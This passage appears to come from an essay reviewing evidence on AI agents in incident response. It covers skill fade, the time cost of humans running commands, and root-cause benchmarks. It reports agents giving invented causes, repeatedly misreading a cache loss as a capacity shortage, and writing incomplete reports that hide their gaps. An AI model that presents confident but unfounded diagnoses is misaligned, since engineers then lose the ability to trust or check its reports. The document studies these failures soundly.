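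*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic puzzles, which people solved alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had used the AI's help in place of their own reasoning tended to improve less.

When engineers are required to run the AI's commands themselves, running them becomes part of the interface, but the requirement doesn't determine whether engineers think about what a command is for.

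Alsaiari and colleagues followed 329 students through a semester and found that direct feedback roughly tripled the odds that a student would revise their work, compared with prompts that only asked them to reflect. Feedback that did both worked better than either alone. Beginners often didn't know what to do with a reflective question. A new engineer could easily get stuck in the same way if a tool of the kind Weakly favors prompted them to consider what might be using up the database connections, and would need a demonstration as well as the question.

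### Support workers during AI outages

The best evidence for Ptacek's side comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies during chats. Workers could use a suggestion, change it or ignore it. On average they resolved 15% more issues per hour with the AI, and the least experienced improved the most. On many measures, workers with two months' experience and the AI did at least as well as those with more than six months' experience and no AI.

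Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at periods when technical failures had stopped the AI's suggestions, to test whether workers had learned from the tool or were only relying on it. Workers who had been using the AI still finished their chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. During these outages, workers were barely faster than before if they had used the AI for one month, but clearly faster if they had used it for three, so they seemed to have learned something from it.

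The improvement during outages appeared among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who often ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people learned by trying the AI's replies and seeing how customers reacted.

This counts somewhat against the view that following an AI's suggestions teaches nothing. Sending a suggested reply and watching the customer's reaction is somewhat like pasting a suggested command and reading its output. An engineer who pastes commands and pays attention to the results may gradually learn which ones are useful, even without having to recall them.

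I would be wary of reading too much into the comparison, though, because support work is far more repetitive.

These workers resolved about two issues an hour, and half of their chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access, so they soon had another chance to use a helpful phrase. An on-call engineer might not see another connection leak for years. The outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers who wrote in during them may have had different problems from those who wrote in at other times. The study measured how long chats lasted, not whether they solved the problem.

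The support workers in the study read the AI's suggestions one at a time and sent every message themselves, so the study doesn't show that people learn from work they never see. An engineer who wakes up to an agent's finished report gets none of that exposure unless they go back through the queries. The study therefore gives some support to Ptacek's belief that people learn from an AI's techniques, but less to the idea that they would learn them while an agent investigates alone.

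A later randomized experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found that weaker support workers gained the most from an AI assistant, while the best workers' service got worse. It left the effects on long-run learning to future research.

### Naming a cause before seeing the agent's

Engineers have to recall what they know when they state a hypothesis before seeing the agent's, but not when they paste a command that the AI chose. Stating a hypothesis first also makes them practice the skill that Ptacek's critics thought engineers wouldn't practice if they were given a finished report.

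In the checkout incident, the agent could run all six commands as soon as the alert arrived but briefly hide its diagnosis. The engineer would look at the error graph and write that the reporting job had probably used up the connections, and that a count of connections by program would confirm it. The agent would then show the count, with three connections for the reporting job and 90 for checkout. The engineer would learn that the guess was wrong and which result disproved it.

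The circuit experiments suggest a different order for beginners. A new engineer would probably learn more by studying a complete investigation, including its dead ends, before going first on a similar incident. As they became familiar with a system, the tool could show them less before prompting them for their own view. A team could decide this separately for each part of production, since few engineers know all of it equally well.

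None of these experiments was a controlled study of incident responders, so none directly supports Weakly's or Ptacek's position. The participants were students, programmers and support workers, and many were tested within an hour or two of practicing. A more direct study would randomly assign on-call engineers to paste commands, approve them, read the agent's report or name a hypothesis first. Some months later, all would handle the same simulated outage without AI.

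## Whether skills fade when agents investigate, and how they can be kept up

Engineers who know how to diagnose faults may lose the skill if an agent does most of the diagnosing. Bainbridge raised this concern in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mainly on industrial plants where computers were taking over from people in the control room.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as slow and unreliable and want to remove them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operators keep whatever is left. Usually this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

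Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn to devise strategies for unusual faults only by trying strategies out and seeing the results. An expert operator who spends years watching a machine do the work may become a beginner again. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work does.

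They also lack context. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would often arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't do this and must act on very little information.

The loss of skill may not show for years, because the first people to supervise a new system used to do the job themselves. Bainbridge worried that such systems were relying on skills that later generations wouldn't have. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

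Suppose an agent handles the online shop's full disks and crashed programs for two years, and the on-call engineer hardly investigates anything in that time. The agent then attributes the checkout errors to the reporting job, stops the job, and calls the engineer when the errors continue. The engineer now has to find a connection leak that the agent missed.

Bainbridge's paper also counts against having the engineer run the agent's commands. She objects to using an operator as a "transducer" because the computer could operate a more reliable device directly. Even when the computer only gives advice, people who follow it react more slowly than if they had worked out the steps themselves, and get no practice at thinking.

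Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down instrument readings. Bainbridge wrote, "Unfortunately people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." An engineer could just as easily paste a table showing 84 stuck connections into a chat without noticing them.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, having them practice on a simulator. In both cases the operator makes the decisions. However, Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and didn't measure how much skill anyone lost.

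### Which skills pilots kept

Airline pilots are a good test of whether skills fade, because computers have flown most of their routes for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

The pilots' manual flying skills had lasted well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with all the automatic flight controls off, but most could still scan the instruments and steer accurately. During the arrival phase, when they flew entirely by hand, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities.

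The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and missed approach (the procedure for abandoning a landing) without a significant error. Seven misjudged where the missed approach began, and six then flew the wrong heading. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they made errors because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

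Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings and then introduced instrument faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked it against the other altimeters. Those five and seven of the others strayed from their assigned altitude.

This matches a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand skills lasted, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills got significantly worse. Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill their pilots had lost.

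In incident response, typing a command and finding the right window are most like hand skill, while knowing what the evidence has ruled out and what to check next is most like navigation. If skills fade in the same pattern here, requiring engineers to run the AI's commands would preserve their typing and window-finding skills, which would last anyway.

Pilots often practice "manual" flying by following a flight director, a display that shows them which control movements to make. This is similar to pasting a command that an AI suggests. Eleven of the 16 pilots did this at least sometimes. Casner and colleagues thought it probably wasn't enough to keep even their instrument scanning sharp.

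Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Following what the automation is doing may help pilots keep their skills, or better pilots may simply concentrate more. If the first explanation is right, an engineer who reads the agent's queries and asks why it chose them may retain more skill than one who just pastes them.

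### Doctors before and after AI

The most widely cited recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI can draw a box around possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

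Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the AI system was introduced. Once introduced, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

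The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The average number of adenomas found per procedure also fell, but that decrease was not statistically significant.

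Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may still know how to find adenomas. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's box may search less thoroughly without it. In people with decades of experience, a drop within three months looks to me more like a change of habit than a loss of knowledge.

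A later trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

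| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. After AI was taken away, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, adjusting for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had not measurably improved with AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

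Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. The experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

The evidence on trainees is even thinner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, but it compared only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five randomized trials and found that AI helped trainees while it was on. It named the effect on their later unaided work as the priority for future research.

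The evidence for a lasting loss is therefore mixed. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a much narrower task than diagnosing an outage, so the pilots' trouble working out what came next is probably the better guide to incident work.

### What responders expect to lose

In the London talk on using Claude in incidents, Palcuie called this the learning problem and said he had no settled answer. If Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, and the engineer approves it and it works, he asked, "what did you learn?" He thinks senior responders are good because they have been through bad incidents and watched colleagues debug the same systems, not because they are smarter than other people. If AI takes over, they stop getting the feedback that built their skill.

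Engineers may also lose a reason to fix the underlying causes of alerts. A small on-call team has a strong incentive to do so, because its members don't want to be woken by the same alert again. Palcuie worried that this incentive would weaken if an agent handled the alerts instead.

Junior engineers may never learn these skills at all if the model handles the easy incidents. They wouldn't have to look through a playbook under pressure or type a rollback command themselves, so they would have little idea how to respond to a serious incident that the model couldn't fix. In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth calls this "never-skilling."

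Engineers used to get some of this training by writing incident reviews. Palcuie would ask a less experienced engineer who had played a small part in an incident to write the review, so that they had to learn how the pieces fitted together. Claude can now draft a readable review from the chat history, but Palcuie finds it bad at identifying causes and wants a person to check the draft before anyone shares it.

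InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports a similar argument from Uptime Labs, a company that trains incident responders. As AI handles routine failures, people are left with the rare and ambiguous ones. They also join after the AI has done the early investigation, so they have less practice and less context. They are still responsible for decisions, but they may no longer have the expertise to make them with confidence.

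J. Paul Reed, who coordinates incidents at the financial technology company Chime, gave a talk that applies Bainbridge's paper to AI, *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*. It includes an example of what happens when nobody has the necessary knowledge. Responders needed to copy a feature from a service written in the programming language Java to one written in Go. They knew little Go, so they had an AI write the code, and they struggled to review it. The new code caused a second incident. Reed estimated that this made the whole episode two to three times longer, but acknowledged that there was no way to prove it.

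These engineers had never known Go well, so they hadn't lost a skill to automation. But the story shows why Reed wants responders to keep their own mental model of how a system's parts affect one another. Without one, they can't tell when the AI's account is wrong.

An audience member asked how to persuade people to maintain this understanding if they can delegate everything to AI. Reed had no simple answer, and pointed out that companies would be asking engineers to care about something the companies had also told them not to care about.

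### Google's case for letting some skills go

Papapanagiotou and colleagues, reliability engineers at Google, call it "counterproductive" to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills" as AI takes over routine mitigation. They want engineers to design the limits within which agents work, check the examples used to evaluate them, and govern their behavior.

There is a good case for this. Google is preparing for AI to help its developers produce about four times as many changes, and can't expect to handle the resulting incidents by hand. Practicing old procedures also leaves engineers less time to prevent failures. Although Palcuie worries about learning, he hopes AI will take over the obvious rollbacks so that engineers can eliminate whole classes of incident.

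Some manual skills may also become obsolete. In the checkout incident, rolling back to version 2.40 was the right response. But if developers had released dozens of other changes since then, a rollback could also have removed security fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers to rely more on switching off individual features and quickly releasing fixes. If they are right, a team that practiced only rollbacks would be poorly prepared. Reed makes a similar concession about programming, where few people still write machine instructions by hand because compilers generate them.

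But compilers rarely hand unfinished work back to a person, and Google's agents do. If AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer along with a record of its investigation. Google has also built a "Red Button" that engineers can press to pause every agent's actions during a catastrophic outage, but they then need to know what to do next.

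Engineers also need diagnostic skill in their new role, because to evaluate an agent they have to tell a correct diagnosis from a merely plausible one. So far they have mostly learned to do this by handling incidents. Google's position is convincing for typing commands and repeating familiar fixes, but much less so for diagnosis.

### When the agent is down too

An agent can fail at the same time as the system it is supposed to investigate. Palcuie's work is the clearest example, because part of his job is to fix Claude when it is down and can't help. Other companies have the same problem when their model provider has an outage. A second provider would help with that, but not if a network or login failure cut off the agent's access to production.

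Bainbridge foresaw a version of this, warning that operators used to computer-generated displays could be in serious trouble if those displays disappeared in an emergency. One suggestion in the paper was to wire the most important instruments directly, so they didn't depend on the computer.

For the online shop, this would mean keeping a few dashboards and a way to log in that work without the agent, and making sure engineers use them. An engineer who hasn't queried the orders database directly for a year may find that their password has expired, or that they no longer know which machine to connect to. Having people paste commands would at least reveal an expired password, but it wouldn't prepare them to choose the commands when the chat is unavailable.

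The support workers who stayed faster during AI outages give some reason for optimism, but they were handling familiar questions. During a major outage, an engineer without the agent is likely to face an unfamiliar problem.

### Drills, minor incidents and hand flying

The most common proposal is to practice away from real incidents. On a game day, a team deliberately breaks something, often in a test copy of production, and responds as if the failure were real. A tabletop exercise takes less work because people only talk through what they would do. Reed recommends simulations and game days partly because they give responders strategies for gaining time that they can recall under pressure.

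Drills don't delay the response to a real incident, but they are hard to make realistic. In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, an essay from the incident-management company PagerDuty, Bird (2026) concedes that responders have nothing as good as a flight simulator. Real incidents don't repeat exactly, and the failures left for people to handle change whenever an agent improves. Bird suggests building exercises from a company's own past incidents, and PagerDuty sells tools for doing so.

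Casner and colleagues found a reason to choose exercises carefully. Seven of their 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but these pilots handled the simulated faults no better than the others. The researchers think the training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

A team that rehearsed the same database outage every year could make the same mistake. Bainbridge pointed out that trainers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, but they can choose one the trainee doesn't know about. The aim is to practice general strategies. A trainer might leak database connections in a copy of the shop one month and let a security certificate expire another month, without telling the responder which kind of fault to expect. The simulator can be simple unless people have to practice fast, precise reactions.

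How often people practice probably matters too. In the 1971 flying experiment, people's mental skills had deteriorated after four months. If diagnostic skills fade at a similar rate, one game day a year isn't enough.

Elizabeth proposes reserving some real incidents for people, even some that the AI could handle. Unlike in drills, nobody knows the answer in advance. Reserving minor incidents would also address Palcuie's fear that junior engineers will miss out on them, though some users would wait longer. Google, by contrast, already lets AI Operator act alone on minor incidents.

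A compromise would be to reserve for engineers only some of the minor incidents that occur during working hours, such as a late internal report. The agent could investigate in the background and show its findings after 20 minutes, or immediately if the problem began to affect customers. This would limit the delay without giving the engineer the answer at the start.

Aviation uses both kinds of practice. US rules require airline pilots to practice some manual flying in simulators. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote hand flying on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable. The alert is advisory, although Elizabeth describes the agency as mandating more manual flying time. Casner and colleagues recommend some additional practice without the flight director, and either more frequent practice at navigation and fault diagnosis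 or more active monitoring of the automation. They question how much monitoring can improve, because people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails.

Doctors have made similar proposals. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people can reasonably practice a task less once a tool does it reliably, as long as institutions preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or gives misleading results. They recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two coauthors describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to establish whether the decline is real before anyone chooses a remedy.

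None of this shows that game days or reserved incidents maintain engineers' diagnostic skills, or which works better. A team could test this by giving its engineers an unfamiliar fault every few months, with the agent and its suggestions turned off, and recording how long they take to find the cause and how often they get it wrong.

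## How much time human execution costs, and how good the agents' diagnoses are

Drills don't slow the response to real incidents, but requiring humans to run diagnostic commands does. The case for letting agents run the commands themselves depends on this delay being long enough to matter, and on an agent with quick access to evidence usually finding the right cause.

### Working out the delay

Suppose an investigation needs *n* commands. Some can run at the same time, while others depend on earlier results, so the commands fall into *d* rounds. If each round takes time *q*, including the model's reasoning, an agent finishes in about *d* × *q*.

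When a person runs the commands, each one also takes handling time *h* to read, paste and run it and copy back the output. The total becomes roughly (*d* × *q*) + (*n* × *h*), so requiring human execution adds about *n* × *h*.

In an illustrative example with assumed figures, a diagnosis takes 20 commands in five rounds. Each round takes 20 seconds, and a person running the commands adds 45 seconds of handling per command. The agent finishes in 100 seconds, while the person takes 16 minutes and 40 seconds, 15 minutes of which is handling.

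The real delay could be longer or shorter. If the AI suggests only one command at a time, it reasons 20 times instead of five, which adds another five minutes. A person who pastes each round's commands as a single batch might cut handling time to under four minutes, though reading a batch carefully takes longer than reading one command.

An agent can also start as soon as the alert fires. Palcuie says that if he starts Claude when he is paged, it has results by the time he reaches his computer five to ten minutes later. An engineer who must run every command can't begin until they reach a computer.

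Agents vary widely in how many queries they make. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, tested an assistant for Kubernetes incidents that made between two and 20 tool calls per incident. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, recorded 5,000 investigations of faults in a demonstration system, and their four most accurate setups averaged between 31 and 54 rounds of queries. At 45 seconds each, the handling time would be:

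| Investigation | Commands or rounds | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout incident | 6 commands | 4.5 minutes |
| ARGUS, average over ten incidents | 8 calls | 6 minutes |
| ARGUS, longest investigation | 20 calls | 15 minutes |
| Lu and colleagues, most accurate setup | 31 rounds | 23 minutes |
| Lu and colleagues, longest average among the top four | 54 rounds | 40 minutes |

These agents ran their own queries, so they had little reason to limit how many they ran. A model instructed to minimize commands might need fewer.

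### When the delay matters

How much a delay harms users depends on how badly the service is failing. An online shop with steady traffic and a target of 99.9% successful purchases can lose the equivalent of about 43 minutes of sales in a 30-day month and still meet its target. An extra 15 minutes uses up three of those minutes if one purchase in five is failing, and all 15, more than a third of the month's allowance, if every purchase is failing.

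The delay matters much less if a team can stop the harm before it knows the cause. When rollbacks are easy, Palcuie recommends rolling back a suspect release and checking whether the errors fall. The delay also matters little when no users are affected yet, or when the team needs only two or three commands to find the cause.

Some incidents last so long that 15 minutes makes little difference. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Microsoft incidents of one severity level. These took about 18 hours on average to mitigate, or 13 hours if engineers had the right troubleshooting guide. Fifteen minutes is about 2% of 13 hours.

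In *The more an AI can break, the less you let it do*, Peter van Onselen describes running every command by hand during a serious incident. His team had inherited a search cache that none of them understood, and one morning new data stopped arriving. He let the AI read the code but gave it no access to production. For each layer of the system, he had the AI write a script. He then read the script until he understood it, ran it himself and copied the data to his own machine, where he could examine it without querying the live system again.

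The fault was in a supplier's index, which had reached a size limit and stopped accepting data without reporting an error. Van Onselen wrote of the process, "It was slow and it was tedious and it worked." With the AI's help, he built tools in an afternoon that he thought would otherwise have taken a fortnight, so the AI probably saved far more time than the pasting took.

Van Onselen's account only weakly supports requiring human execution, because an agent could have both written and run the same scripts. He would have preferred to give the AI read-only permission that made destructive actions impossible. He pasted commands because he hadn't built that yet, and he wasn't sure how much of his caution was prudence rather than nerves.

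### Measured effects on recovery

The best evidence that AI help shortens incidents comes from Google. One of its systems gives the on-call engineer a single likely cause, with steps for checking it and links to relevant logs or dashboards. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that in an A/B test, which compares results with and without a tool, these hypotheses cut mean time to mitigate (MTTM) by 10%. MTTM is the average time from the start of an incident until its harm stops.

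Google also has investigation dashboards that gather the evidence for an incident on one page. Product teams have added more than a hundred automated checks, which look for symptoms in parallel. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the dashboards reduced MTTM by roughly 44% for supported incidents, but don't explain how they measured this. The dashboards may mainly support familiar failures, so the effect on other incidents could be smaller.

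Neither result compares agent-run with human-run commands. Both tools automatically gather evidence and interpret it, so the savings could come from either step. A company could separate the two effects by giving every engineer the same AI and randomly choosing, for each incident, whether the AI runs its own queries or a person has to paste them.

In the A/B test, a tool that provides a likely cause saved only a tenth of the total time. This may be because engineers still have to check the suggested cause, choose a mitigation and wait for it to work.

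Vendors report larger savings, though often from a single incident they chose to publicize. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026), the company's AI assistant found the root cause of an outage in eight minutes, while its on-call engineers took 28. A newly released, AI-written database query was using up the database connections. The engineers spent most of their time working out whether their own release was to blame, while also reverting releases and restarting clusters. The company doesn't report how much recovery time, if any, the assistant saved or could have saved. Grafana Labs sells the assistant, so it has little reason to publish an incident that the assistant got wrong.

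Anthropic's *Claude on call* covers more incidents, but is also a company's account of its own product. Claude is the first to investigate when the systems that test and release Anthropic's code fail. It takes a median of 14 minutes to post its first analysis, though in the fastest cases it has identified the cause within four. Anthropic gives no comparable figures for engineers working alone, and acknowledges that Claude isn't always right the first time.

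How much time AI saves probably depends on what the engineer already knows. Senja and colleagues showed ARGUS's reports to six on-call engineers, who estimated savings of 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system but only two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes problems. One engineer also valued being able to decide whether an off-hours alert needed attention without opening a laptop, which would be impossible if a person had to run each query.

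### Questions a person wouldn't have asked

Agents may also find things that a person would never have looked for. On one New Year's Eve, when few staff were working, Anthropic's servers began returning internal errors on requests to one of its models. Palcuie asked Claude to look into the errors.

Claude traced the errors to a bug in the code that processes images. But that code had been running for weeks, and nobody had triggered the bug until that night. Claude pulled some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had begun sending such requests at roughly the same time.

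Those accounts were among about 4,000 that someone had created at nine a minute, using the same email provider and template. The other 3,800 hadn't sent any requests. Claude concluded that the real problem was fraud.

Palcuie would have looked only at the errors and reported the bug to the developers responsible. He wouldn't have paged the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve.

Palcuie values Claude partly because it can run many queries in parallel, but most of these queries had to run in sequence because each depended on the previous result. It probably mattered more here that each additional question took almost no effort. Claude had explained the errors as soon as it found the bug, and an engineer pasting commands by hand could reasonably have stopped there. Having humans run the commands can therefore slow a team down and also lead it to skip questions it would otherwise have asked.

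Parallel queries are more useful at the start of an investigation. Palcuie recommends giving an agent the query behind an alert and telling it to look for things he wouldn't normally check. Claude can then break the problem down by region, cloud provider and error type, and compare it with the previous week's traffic. In another incident, a new colleague who hadn't yet trained for on-call work pointed Claude at the logs. Claude found the failing line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

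Zhao and colleagues also conclude that much of agents' advantage in production comes from the evidence they gather, not from better reasoning about the same evidence. If they're right, limiting an agent to the queries a person has the patience to paste would make it much less useful.

This kind of investigation takes preparation. Palcuie had written instructions explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and a shared company file told Claude where to find the data. He chose the New Year's Eve incident to illustrate what his company's model does best.

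### Quick evidence, wrong cause

Palcuie's talk also describes a type of incident that Claude kept getting wrong. When Claude writes a reply, its servers save intermediate calculations in a cache so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for every new word. If the servers lose the cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many conversations. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and both later fall together.

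Claude repeatedly interpreted this as a capacity shortage and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about caches to Claude's instructions, but he expected Claude to confuse correlation with causation in other situations. He also thought a new team member would immediately believe the capacity explanation, when the team needed to find out what had happened to the cache. Claude already had the relevant graph, so faster queries would not have corrected its diagnosis.

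People can make similar mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Thirty minutes later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't resolved the incident. The cause was another program, whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%.

That mistake wasted 30 minutes, twice the illustrative 15-minute delay. If a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 minutes, a rule that adds 15 minutes to every investigation must make a wrong diagnosis 50 percentage points less likely to break even. If a wrong diagnosis wastes two hours, a reduction of 12.5 points is enough. The delay is therefore easier to justify when mistakes waste more time, but only if running commands helps people notice those mistakes.

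Lorin Hochstein, who writes the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, thinks a single agent will always be prone to fixating on one explanation, just as a single person is. His post *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026) is about what the new AI products for incident response leave out. According to daily.dev's summary, incidents will always require several agents or people to work together and keep one another informed about current hypotheses and actions, and no current product tries to coordinate this.

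But using several agents doesn't guarantee a second opinion. Zhao and colleagues warn that agents can share a false assumption and agree without independent evidence. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the least accurate system had several specialized agents vote on a diagnosis. It was right in 42.6% of cases, though it also had the disadvantage of not gathering new evidence during the diagnosis.

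### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give a better idea of how often agents are wrong than individual stories do. Researchers usually break part of a test system on purpose, or use data from a past failure, and check whether the agent can identify the cause. Zhao and colleagues review two recent examples, ORCA-bench and OpenRCA 2.0. Their results appear below with those of two other 2026 studies:

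| Test | Result | What the task leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA-bench: 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system, with access to its code | Agents gave invented causes in up to 40% of cases | Variation between systems, since it uses only one |
| OpenRCA 2.0: 500 cases that label each step from cause to symptom | 76.0% accuracy at naming a correct service, 61.5% for a verified causal path, 20.7% for the complete set of causes | Naturally occurring faults, and whether the service recovers |
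| Lu and colleagues: 500 faults in a demonstration ticket-booking system | The best setup named a faulty service in 90.0% of cases | Naturally occurring faults, and whether the service recovers |
| Huang and colleagues: two public benchmarks, using general-purpose agents | 36.1% accuracy on average across four models, and 51.2% for the best | Past experience with the system, and whether the service recovers |

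The scores vary so much partly because the studies define a correct diagnosis differently. Lu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it named a service where the fault began. Huang and colleagues also required the type of fault and the time it started, where the benchmark specified them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% in the first study and 26.8% in the second, though the studies also used different cases and different software around the model.

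In the checkout incident, an agent could pass the easier kind of test by naming the checkout service. The engineer would still need to know that version 2.41 was leaking connections before choosing a rollback over a restart.

Lu and colleagues also asked agents to map how each fault spread between services. They scored the links in each map from 0 to 1, penalizing missing and invented links. Even when agents had named the right service, no setup averaged more than 0.67. An agent can therefore give the right answer with a partly wrong explanation, which makes its reasoning harder for an engineer to check.

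The researchers then examined 154 failed investigations by one agent framework, 50 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 using the weaker model Qwen. Many runs had more than one problem:

| Problem in failed investigations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what a service's telemetry meant, such as confusing the service making a request with the one receiving it | 86.0% | 61.5% |
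| Never tested a claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Blamed the service with the most obvious symptoms | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Took missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Never compared the incident with normal behavior | 26.0% | 51.9% |

Hochstein's concern about fixation has some support here, but fixation was far from the most common problem. Letting an agent query freely makes it easier for the agent to run a missing test or compare an incident with an ordinary day, but helps much less when the agent misunderstands the data it already has.

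Lu and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by giving agents an overview of the available data, asking them to check their approach at the start, and having them reconcile their answer with the evidence at the end. Accuracy improved by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations they tested. The agents left fewer gaps in their investigations, but they didn't misunderstand telemetry significantly less often.

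Longer investigations weren't more successful either. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct runs averaged 30.5 rounds of queries and incorrect ones 38.2. Harder cases may take longer, so this doesn't mean that extra queries cause mistakes. But if an agent has searched for much longer than usual, that may be a good reason to bring in a person.

Experience with a particular system seems to help agents a lot. Huang and colleagues built OpsHarness, software that saves lessons from an agent's earlier diagnoses and supplies them in later ones. It raised average accuracy on the public benchmarks from 36.1% to 59.0%, and accuracy on data from production changes at one company from 24% to 74%.

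In one of that company's incidents, the agent ranked the correct cause third. An engineer checked the list and confirmed the correct cause. When the same failure happened again the next day, the agent ranked that cause first and finished in under two minutes. OpsHarness therefore still relied on someone who could recognize the correct diagnosis.

Benchmark results also go out of date quickly. The best agent in the original OpenRCA paper solved 11.34% of its cases. Huang and colleagues later tested agents on a held-out part of the same benchmark, and one using GPT-5.5 solved 44.9%. They excluded models such as Claude Opus because running them on every incident would be very expensive, so a company willing to pay more might get better results.

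None of these benchmarks measured how quickly a real service recovered. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 language-model systems, none of which had undergone a controlled test of its effect on recovery in production. Google's A/B test is one of the few such tests in this field.

### Trust in diagnoses and in fixes

Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test cluster. ARGUS named the correct root cause every time, even when three different faults triggered the same alert. Engineers also need to know what to do about the cause, and ARGUS was less reliable at telling them that.

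Two raters then judged the reports in more detail, with an on-call engineer settling disagreements. They found eight diagnoses fully correct and two partly correct. Seven sets of recommended fixes were specific enough to carry out, and one was partly so. Of the two that did not meet this standard, one gave only general advice and the other told the engineer to look for a software image in the wrong registry.

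The six engineers who read these reports all used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, but they all questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." The engineers all worked at one company and mostly discussed faults the researchers had chosen, so their trust doesn't establish that ARGUS would be right in real incidents.

The engineers also described a diagnosis that was correct but incomplete. In a real incident, ARGUS reported that a job had failed because Kubernetes couldn't download its software image. ARGUS had no access to the company's AWS account, so it didn't discover that an automatic cleanup policy had deleted the image. The report didn't make this gap obvious.

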